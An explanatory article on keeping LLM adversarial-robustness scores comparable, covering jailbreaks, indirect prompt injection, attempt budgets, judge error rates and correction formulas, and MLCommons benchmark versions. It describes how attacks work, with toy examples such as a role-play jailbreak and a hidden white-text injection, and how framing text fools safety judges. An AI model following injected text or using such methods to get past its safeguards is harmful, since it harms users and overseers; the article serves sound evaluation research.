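# Keeping adversarial robustness scores comparable when attack suites keep changing

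## What is a robustness score, and why do the attacks behind it keep changing?

The adversarial robustness of a language model is its ability to follow its rules when someone deliberately tries to make it break them. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons, and some add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Testers measure how well these safeguards hold by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks work. The robustness score is that count, usually given as a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, but the scores are hard to compare with the previous model's because testers keep changing the attacks.

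Most of these tests use one of two kinds of attack. The first, a jailbreak, is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse. For example, a bookshop owner might tell the shop's chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. When a customer asks who the murderer is, the chatbot politely refuses. The customer then tries to get the same answer by asking for a short scene in which two librarians gossip about the last chapter, and the chatbot writes one that names the murderer.

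Indirect prompt injection comes from someone other than the user. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), it is possible because these systems take in data and instructions through the same channel, so a third party who controls something the model reads can add instructions to it. Suppose a user wants a summary of a web page about hiking boots, and the page's author has hidden a line in white type telling AI assistants to finish with a pancake recipe. If the summary ends with a pancake recipe, the injection has worked. NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed.

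### From seed prompt to score

A benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026 shows the usual steps of a test run. The run begins with seed prompts, which are plainly worded harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes 264 seeds, with 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. An attack then transforms the seed, for instance by setting it inside a role-play or encoding the text. The testers send both the plain seed and the attacked version to each target model, the model whose resistance they are measuring. The eight target models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

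Next comes the judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model. MLCommons uses several language models in sequence. They check for a refusal, decode the response if it is in cipher, and rate it on two questions: does it treat the harmful act as acceptable, and how much practical help does it give? A fixed rule turns the ratings into a verdict. The attack success rate is then a simple fraction:

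attack success rate = attacked responses judged unsafe ÷ all attacked responses judged

A lower score means a more robust model. Across the eight models, the judge found 18.65% of responses under attack unsafe. But it also found 11.08% of responses to the plain seeds unsafe, so more than half of the score was present without any attack. Maple and colleagues therefore also report the resilience gap, which is the safe-response rate on plain seeds minus the safe-response rate under attack. Here it was 7.57 percentage points.

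Other testers count goals instead of responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. The attacker gets up to K responses for each harmful goal, and the goal counts as broken if any of them passes the judge. K is the attempt budget, and increasing it can raise the score but never lower it.

Either kind of percentage is meant to estimate an underlying quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. For a robustness score, the estimand is roughly the chance that an attacker of a given type and budget will succeed against a given model at given settings, over some range of requests and by some judge's standard. Changing any of these conditions changes the estimand, even when the test keeps its name. The range of requests alone can make a large difference. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI,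 describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow class of biological-misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

A robustness score also depends on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. MLCommons uses static attacks, in which testers fix the prompts in advance and send them regardless of how the target model behaves. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target. In a common automated form, an attacking model reads each refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again until the judge records a success or the budget runs out. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of both kinds on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static obfuscation, which disguises the wording, had almost stopped working, so a tester who ran only static attacks would have reported a nearly invulnerable model.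 But the strongest adaptive search still broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

Researchers made three well-known attempts to standardise such tests in 2024. Before that, most groups built their own. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine set-ups in earlier work and found that one neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's response, could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench, released in February, included 510 harmful behaviours and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. StrongREJECT appeared the same month, with 313 forbidden prompts and a stricter judge. JailbreakBench followed in April with 100 behaviours, a public archive of working attack prompts and a leaderboard. The models first tested with these benchmarks, such as Llama-2 and GPT-4, have long been superseded.

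### Why testers change the suite

An attack suite is the set of attacks, seed prompts and settings that make up one version of a test. The most obvious reason to change it is that people find new attacks. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and that the assessment may change as new attacks appear. NIST's catalogue includes an attack that starts with innocent-looking messages and works towards the forbidden topic over several turns. A suite of single messages cannot test for that kind of attack.

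Attacks also become less effective over time. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried the most popular role-play template from a public jailbreak website. It worked on 90% of the requests to Vicuna, a small open model, and on none of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. Their other results are consistent with this, since an automated attack still worked on 71% of the same requests to GPT-3.5, so the model was hardly robust in general. Training on published attacks can have a similar effect. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Some of the attacks are several years old, and the models of the time may have been more vulnerable.

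A suite also stops being useful when scores reach the floor or the ceiling. OpenAI calls this saturation in its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), and regularly updates its tests because older methods stop showing meaningful differences between models. The Decoder reported a score at the floor, an attack success rate of zero for Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which no later model can improve on. Zero does not mean the model is immune, since a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still get through 129 independent scenarios without a failure about one time in twenty. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025) describes a month-long public contest at the ceiling, where attackers broke all 50 AI agents, whichever company's model the agent ran on, so the agents could not be ranked by whether they failed.

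Sometimes the attacks stay the same but the judge changes. Many early judges counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase-matching overrated the responses by 0.484 on average, while their own rubric was off by 0.012. Their explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets a useless answer.

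*JailMeter* (2026) compares eight judging methods on a single data set and finds that the StrongREJECT judge now undercounts successful jailbreaks, recognising only 25.71% of them. The MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe, and MLCommons plans a new design for version 1.1. A better judge will change the scores even if the models stay the same.

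Smaller repairs can go unnoticed because the test keeps its name. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version in a UK government collection of tests, has 324 forbidden prompts and a score from 0 to 5, while the 2024 paper has 313 prompts and a score from 0 to 1. Its changelog for February 2026 records a fix to the way the software picks the judge. A changelog is the right place for such a fix, but a reader who sees "StrongREJECT" above two columns of figures would not guess that the tests behind them could differ.

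Finally, attacks change because the products being tested change. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Models now also browse the web, run code and send messages for their users. An attacker may want such an agent to do something, such as post the user's password in public, which a test that grades only written answers cannot record. New types of input cause the same problem. JailbreakBench was text only, although HarmBench already had 110 behaviours that combined text with images. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Opus 5 covers agents that write code or operate a computer, and it introduces multi-turn tests on election integrity. The MLCommons benchmark still leaves out images, tools and conversations of more than one turn, so it will have to expand to cover the products people use.

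### How a change of suite can pass for progress

In an invented example, a developer's old model fails on 40% of suite 1 and 15% of suite 2. Its successor is tested a year later, when the testers have moved on to suite 2, and fails on 20% of it. The developer can truthfully announce that the failure rate has halved from 40% to 20%, even though the successor does worse than the old model on suite 2.

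| Failure rate (invented figures) | Suite 1 | Suite 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 15% |
| Successor | not run | 20% |

The old model did not change between its two runs, so its score dropped from 40% to 15% entirely because suite 2 is 25 points easier for it. On suite 2, the successor does 5 points worse than the old model. The 20-point improvement in the announcement is the 25 points from the easier suite minus those 5 points.

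The empty cell, the successor's failure rate on suite 1, could also change the comparison. If the successor failed on 30% of suite 1, it would be better than the old model against the old attacks and worse against the new ones, so there would be no single answer to which model is more robust. The five-point difference is also small enough that chance could easily produce it if suite 2 contained only 100 goals.

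The table contains three different comparisons, which readers often confuse. The suite 2 column compares two models on one suite, and most people assume a falling score reflects this kind of comparison. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) relays a real example from a single injection benchmark, on which an attacker with 15 attempts had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and a 2.0% chance against Opus 5. With one attempt, the chances were 0.5% and 0.2%. OpenAI also reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

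Comparisons like these are good evidence about the models if the rest of the test is the same. The number of attempts allowed is easy to overlook. Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts is four times worse than Opus 4.8's figure for a single attempt, even though Opus 5 is the better model. A suite can also be unfair to one of the models it tests. MLCommons doesn't test models on attacks they helped to create, because those attacks would be partly tailored to them. It missed one, a small Qwen model, and Maple and colleagues warn that the model's resilience gap may look larger than it should.

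The old model's row shows one model's scores on two suites, so any difference between them comes from the tests. Chao and colleagues found such a difference when they ran a well-known automated attack and got somewhat lower success rates than earlier papers had reported. Their targets included Llama-2, an open model whose weights had not changed in the meantime. They attributed the drop mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

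The diagonal, from 40% to 20%, compares two models on two suites, so it mixes the change in the models with the change in the tests. Readers make the same kind of comparison when they set this year's headline figure beside last year's. For example, MLCommons reported an average resilience gap for text models of 19.8 points in version 0.5 and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against taking the fall as direct evidence of safer models, since the models, seed prompts, attacks and judge all differ between the two versions. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure.

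## When do two attack success rates measure the same thing?

Two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimates are accurate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions. They take their approach from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

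They compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't show that the new drug is better, because fewer people survive three years than two, whichever drug they take. This mistake is harder to spot in a robustness test, where both figures are called attack success rates.

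### What a score is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model to define the estimand, which is the probability that an attack succeeds. The threat model's success criteria define which responses count as a success. Its distribution of goals sets which harmful requests matter and how often each kind comes up. Its conditions cover everything else, such as the attempt budget and the target model's settings.

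Testers can't observe that probability, so they estimate it, using a judge in place of the success criteria and a few hundred seed prompts in place of the distribution of goals. A comparison can go wrong in two ways. It lacks conceptual coherence if testers who knew both probabilities exactly still couldn't tell which model is safer, as with the two-year and three-year survival rates. It lacks measurement validity if the scores are poor estimates of those probabilities, for example because the judge makes mistakes.

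Changing the judge can change the measurement error or the quantity being estimated. Suppose the old judge often mistook a polite change of subject for compliance, and the new one doesn't. The estimand is the same, and the measurement has improved. But if the new judge also requires the answer to be useful to a criminal, the success criteria have changed, and the old and new scores estimate different things.

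Repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains its new model on a benchmark's prompts, the unchanged benchmark no longer measures what it measured on the old model. Different tests can also be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, which testers would have to measure with different materials in English and French but under one definition. Benchmarks that have to replace their attacks may therefore still produce comparable scores, but their testers need evidence that the old and new materials measure the same thing.

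### How many attempts does the attacker get?

The main case in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and scored 0.89. The older attack searched for a string of characters to add to the request, and scored 0.31. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

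But their attack collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this works nearly as well as having the judge check every response, so 0.89 is roughly the chance that at least one of the 392 responses passes. The older attack improved its string over 500 steps and then collected a single response.

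The effect of extra attempts is easy to work out if every attempt on a request has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 and an attack gets K = 392 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. To score 0.89, the attack would need to work only about once in 180 attempts. The published figures therefore don't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which the older attack would also get 392 responses, using strings from different steps of its search.

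The formula applies to one request at a time, and two models with the same average success rate on a single attempt can have very different averages after many attempts. For example, out of ten requests, two might always succeed on one model and the other eight never succeed, while on another model each of the ten succeeds 20% of the time. Both models score 20% with one attempt per request. With 49 attempts, the first model still scores 20%, while the second scores almost 100%.

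Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they reran the Llama 2 experiment. With one response per request, the score stayed at about 0.2 under most settings. With the best of 49 responses, it rose as they increased the temperature, the main setting for randomness. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before. These small chances barely affect the average, but they add up over 49 attempts.

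Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, show that a score is hard to convert from one attempt budget to another. They ran three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 requests from HarmBench. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

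They then tried to predict the score at 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula gave an average error of 12.0 percentage points, and the predictions were almost always too low. One reason is that a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. If its true chance were one in 500 per attempt, as it might be, it would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

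Feng and colleagues reduced the error to 1.7 points by using a beta distribution to estimate how the chances vary across requests. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is a constant fitted to each combination of attack, target model and judge. If α is 0.4, doubling the attempts breaks about a quarter of the remaining requests. So testers can sometimes convert between budgets, but they need the results for each request, not just the headline percentage.

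Extra attempts also help an attacker who uses no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, the judge rated at least one response as a successful attack. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

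The 83% and 88% come from different judges, and reaching 83% took a temperature of 2.0, far above normal use. Still, the original comparison gave the jailbreaks about 50 attempts and the plain prompts only one, so some of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage probably came from the extra attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. None of their 50 plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B with a single response. With 100 responses each, half did, according to the strictest of their three judges on this test. The resilience gap also compares plain and attacked prompts, so it is only fair if both get the same number of attempts.

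Nguyen and colleagues also found that the attempt budget could change which attack looked stronger. They tested eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 requests throughout. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of the requests, and an attack that buries the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32%. But the rewording attack could use up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction attack had only one. When both could use up to five, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%.

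The smaller budget doesn't explain the whole reversal, because the rewording attack also went from five starting points to one. The researchers also ran the full experiment only once, and two of the three models date from 2023. The study is good evidence that attack rankings can depend on the budget, but it provides little information about how often this happens with current models.

Even with a fixed budget, one attack can have several success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried nine configurations of an automated rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 requests. The best configuration had a 69% success rate and the average was 39.7%, while 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one configuration. Success rates varied even more for an attack that teaches the model a made-up code. Its best configuration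 reached 81%, the average across all 36 was 15.9%, and every request succeeded under at least one configuration.

A tester who reports the best configuration one year and the average the next could therefore announce a large improvement in a model that hasn't changed. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal want researchers to publish all three figures. The combined figure may be higher partly because an attacker who tries 36 configurations also gets 36 responses. To find out how much the variety helps, testers would have to compare the combined figure with the success rate from 36 attempts at the best configuration.

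### Are the requests really harmful?

The seed prompts can also make a score misleading. In the comparison by Chu and colleagues, each prompt was supposed to request something that AI companies' usage policies forbid. Jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One prompt clearly asked for something the policy forbade, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many only asked whether the model could do something, such as write scripts for calling voters.

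Harmless prompts raise the attack success rate even without an attack. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts succeeded as plain requests. If the testers later replaced the harmless prompts with harmful ones, a model that readily answers harmless questions would appear to have become safer.

Comparisons between topics have a related problem, since nobody has checked that the prompts are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A higher score for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder. Topic scores would be easier to interpret if the prompts were a representative sample of what people ask a deployed system, because the scores would then measure how often the system misbehaves on each topic in real use.

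### How much can the judge change the score?

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data and translate the answer back. Keyword matching, which only looks for stock refusal phrases, counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A classifier trained on human preferences counted 94, and Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions, counted 4 (2.7%). The translation attacks ranked last among the eight attacks under Qwen3 but first under the other two judges.

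The researchers read one response from Vicuna to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 responses only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching would have counted these as successes because they contain no refusal.

Qwen3 wasn't the strictest judge for every attack. It found successes in 37.3% of cases for the fiction attack, while the classifier found none. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual responses, so they couldn't say how often each judge was wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from different criteria rather than error. Keyword matching tests whether the model avoided refusing, while StrongREJECT tests whether it gave a specific and convincing answer, and a response can easily meet one criterion and fail the other.

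Changing the judge can also change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate. Call the true rate a. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Real successes make up a fraction a of the responses and contribute TPR × a to the score. Failures make up the remaining 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). Adding the two gives:

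expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
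| The other model | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |

The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, so reporting its accuracy wouldn't alert readers to the problem. Real models that respond in unusual ways can cause the same problem. In the 2024 paper with the two Claude scores, both judges often mistook a certain type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

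To recover the true rate, first rewrite the formula as score = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, and then solve for a:

a = (score − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two models in the table, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60, which both equal 0.5. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning that the judge does better than guessing.

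The rewritten formula also shows why false positives matter most for robust models. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05. A model with a true rate of 2% would score 6.7%, and one with a true rate of 1% would score 5.85%. The true rate halves, but the score falls by less than a percentage point because most of it consists of false positives. As models improve, testers need a judge with fewer false positives to detect the improvement.

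Testers have to estimate the TPR and FPR from human-labelled responses, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels the correction needs in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In one example, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and the raw score is 30%, all of which the correction would attribute to false positives. Even with unlimited responses for the judge to score, testers would need about 200 human-labelled responses to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. Many of the differences developers report between models are smaller than 10 points.

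The correction can make a comparison less accurate if testers measure the judge's error rates on one model and apply them to another. In a test of biology questions in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33.0 points behind.

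The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake. With human labels for each model's own answers and a method that relies less on a weak judge, Fiedler got the direction right but still overestimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. The questions came from exams and were not jailbreaks, but the arithmetic is the same. A developer that measures its judge's errors on last year's model and reuses them for this year's could also reverse the comparison.

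### How accurate are the judges?

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The others were small general-purpose language models given short instructions. The last column of the table below, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate each judge would have reported for these responses.

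| Judge | Share of harmful responses flagged | Share of flagged responses that were harmful | Resulting attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

So the same responses could give a score of 53% or 3%. The language models flagged few harmless responses but missed many harmful ones, which shows that a judge can be right nearly every time it flags a response and still be useless for measuring a success rate. The models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so the results probably understate what a good language-model judge can do.

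Gao also added harmless framing text around the harmful responses without changing their content. This changed between 57% and 100% of the language models' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. A different method, which used access to the classifier's internal weights, changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Human annotators checked 80 of the changed cases and concluded that all were still harmful. The framing result is more worrying for comparisons over time. If a new model tends to put polite disclaimers around its answers, a weak judge may score it as safer even when it gives the same help.

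As a simple correction, Gao recommends multiplying the score by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This works fairly well for the classifier on this data set, where it lowers the score from 53% to 44%. Gao points out that it doesn't help with a judge that misses many harmful responses.

Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so it doesn't carry over to a more robust model. Gao's figures imply that the classifier has an FPR of about 0.16. If a model's true rate were 5%, the classifier would report about 20%. Multiplying by the precision from Gao's data would give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The formula with TPR and FPR would give 5%, as long as those two rates hadn't changed.

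That condition is often doubtful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five types of attack, including plain requests. It tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on the target model. For plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

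The same classifier was right 90% of the time in Gao's test. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of responses. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of the responses in an ordinary test. Their result describes how judges perform on difficult cases, and it can't show how many harmful responses the judge that did the flagging missed. But difficult cases are common in a robustness test, because attacks often produce strange or incoherent answers.

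GPT-5-mini, a newer judge, did better in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), which studies attacks that hide a request in symbols or images. Compared with human labels, it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses and missed 23% of harmful ones. It called half of the responses harmful, but the formula gives a success rate of (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ (0.77 − 0.05), or about 62%, so even this judge understated the rate by some 12 points.

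A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of failed responses (its false positive rate), and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of only 1% would count about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 attempts, even if no attack had worked. After 392 attempts, it would count about 98%.

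Schwinn and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. One of their attacks sends up to 10,000 random variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they corrected for the judge's precision. So testers can't use error rates for single responses to correct a score that counts the best of many. They need to check against human labels how often the whole procedure, including the selection of the best response, scores a goal correctly.

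### What testers should save for a later rescoring

Testers can fix many of these problems later if they keep good records. The most useful record is the full text of every response, including the failures, along with the prompt that produced it. A new judge can then score the old responses, so that the same judge scores last year's model and this year's. The human labels are also worth keeping because, as Fiedler notes, testers can measure a new judge's error rates on the old labelled responses without paying for new labels.

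A record of every attempt also lets testers recalculate a score for a smaller budget. If c of n independent responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K of them includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. For example, a request with 5 successes in 100 responses has about a 42% chance of being broken within 10 attempts. Feng and colleagues point out that this method can't be used for budgets larger than the original one, where the success rate has to be predicted.

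The settings matter because they are part of what the score estimates. Nguyen and colleagues list the model version, system instructions, temperature, random seeds, and the attack's configuration and stopping rules. For the judge, they recommend saving the version, instructions, success threshold, the code that extracts the score, and the scores before any rescaling. Such details are easily lost. Their own paper grew out of a thesis that doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their main case because the existing records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

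Rescoring works best for static attacks, where the judge doesn't affect which prompts the model receives. Many adaptive attacks stop as soon as the judge labels a response a success. If a better judge later labels that response a failure, the testers can't tell whether the next attempt would have worked. To find out, they would have to continue the attack on the old model, which is only possible if they still have access to it.

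## What can a versioned benchmark say about change between releases?

Readers should be able to tell from a benchmark's version number which scores they can compare. MLCommons has numbered the versions of its jailbreak benchmark 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The benchmark's average resilience gap fell from 19.8 to 7.57 points, but Maple and colleagues warn that this isn't direct evidence of safer models. The papers on the three versions give enough detail to work out how much some of the changes between versions could matter.

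### From 0.5 to 1.0

MLCommons already had a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which tests models on plainly worded harmful requests. For version 0.5, described in *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) sent 1,200 AILuminate prompts to 39 open-weight text models, first unchanged and then with each attack applied. They didn't name the models, because they meant the release as a draft to check that the method worked.

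Version 0.7 followed in February 2026 without scores, and MLCommons (2026) announced it as "not a Benchmark release". Its main product was a classification of attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by how they work. For example, one family makes small changes to the wording, and another hides the request in an encoding. Every attack belongs to exactly one class. When a new kind of attack appears, it gets a new class and the old attacks stay where they are. Otherwise, a class's score could change just because testers had moved attacks in or out of it.

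In the 0.7 paper, Maple and colleagues explain that they held back scores because they had not analyzed the judge's accuracy for each attack family. Without that analysis, they couldn't distinguish a weak model from a judge that consistently misclassified one type of response. They wanted the next release to check the judge separately for each family. The 1.0 paper still reports only one pair of error rates across all attacks.

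Version 1.0 kept the paired testing from 0.5 and the classification from 0.7, and changed nearly everything else.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Kinds of harm | 12 | 11 |
| Attacks scored | At least 19 | 11 |
| Text models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Judge | One language model | Several language models in sequence |
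| Unsafe responses to plain seeds | 20.11% | 11.08% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.93% | 18.65% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.57 points |

At least one of these changes made no difference to the average gap. MLCommons dropped the specialised advice category, which covers areas such as medicine and law, because its rules allow full answers to those questions as long as the model adds a disclaimer. The average gap is still 19.8 points when that category is also left out of the 0.5 results.

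### What the resilience gap measures

The resilience gap compares a model's safe-response rates with and without attacks. Both rates come from the same seeds and judge, so within one version the difference should mostly reflect the attacks.

A smaller gap between a model's unsafe response rates with and without attacks doesn't always mean a safer model. Suppose an old model gives unsafe responses to 20% of plain requests and 25% of attacked ones, and its successor to 2% and 15%. The successor is safer in both conditions, yet its gap is 13 points, compared with 5 for the old model. Attacks had less room to raise the old model's rate because it already failed on a fifth of plain requests.

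The gap is also a net figure. An attack can turn safe responses into unsafe ones on some seeds and do the opposite on others, perhaps because the model no longer understands the request. If each happens on 10% of the seeds, the gap is zero. Goel and colleagues therefore propose counting the changes in each direction separately.

Subtracting the plain rate doesn't make two versions comparable either, because the gap still depends on how firmly models refuse the chosen seeds and how strong the chosen attacks are. Both changed between versions 0.5 and 1.0.

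### Different seeds and attacks

For 1.0, MLCommons ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts on twelve models and kept those for which the judge found at least two unsafe responses. It ranked these by how many models had responded safely, took the top 75 for each kind of harm, and had two reviewers choose 24 that were clear and easy to transform. This process selected requests that models usually refuse but occasionally answer. Such requests suit a jailbreak test because the attack has a refusal to overcome, but they also tend to produce a low rate of unsafe responses when used without an attack, whichever models are tested.

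Results for single categories moved in opposite directions between versions 0.5 and 1.0. In 0.5, models gave unsafe responses to 24.8% of plain requests about violent crime. In 1.0 the figure was 1.6%, or three responses out of 192. The figure for hate rose from 11.1% to 17.7%, taking it from the lowest of any category to the second highest, after sexual content. General progress in safety training wouldn't explain why one category improved so much while another got worse. New seeds and a new standard for what counts as unsafe are more likely reasons, although the models differed too.

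The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Goel and colleagues found that the two most effective attacks in version 0.5 greatly reduced safety, while the weakest had almost no effect. Since every attack has equal weight, testers can lower the average effect by adding weak attacks. Goel and colleagues concluded that the results would "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

MLCommons built twelve attacks for 1.0 but left one out of the scores because the judge couldn't handle it. That attack was the only one in the deceptive framing category. If it had been as effective as role-play and templates, the most effective category at 35.7%, the average unsafe rate under attack would have been about 20.1%, and the headline gap would have been about 9.0 points, almost a fifth larger.

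For each attack, MLCommons also picked the settings that worked best on three development models. This makes the attacks stronger than a random choice of settings would, but they may be less well suited to models unlike those three. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, so outsiders can't check how many of the attacks from version 0.5 are still in use.

### How the choice of models changed the average

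Goel and colleagues started from the top 100 open-weight models on a public leaderboard and tested as many as they could run without trouble. For 1.0, MLCommons ranked models by monthly downloads in two size classes, split at 31 billion parameters, and allowed each company one model per class. Eight models completed the test, three small and five large.

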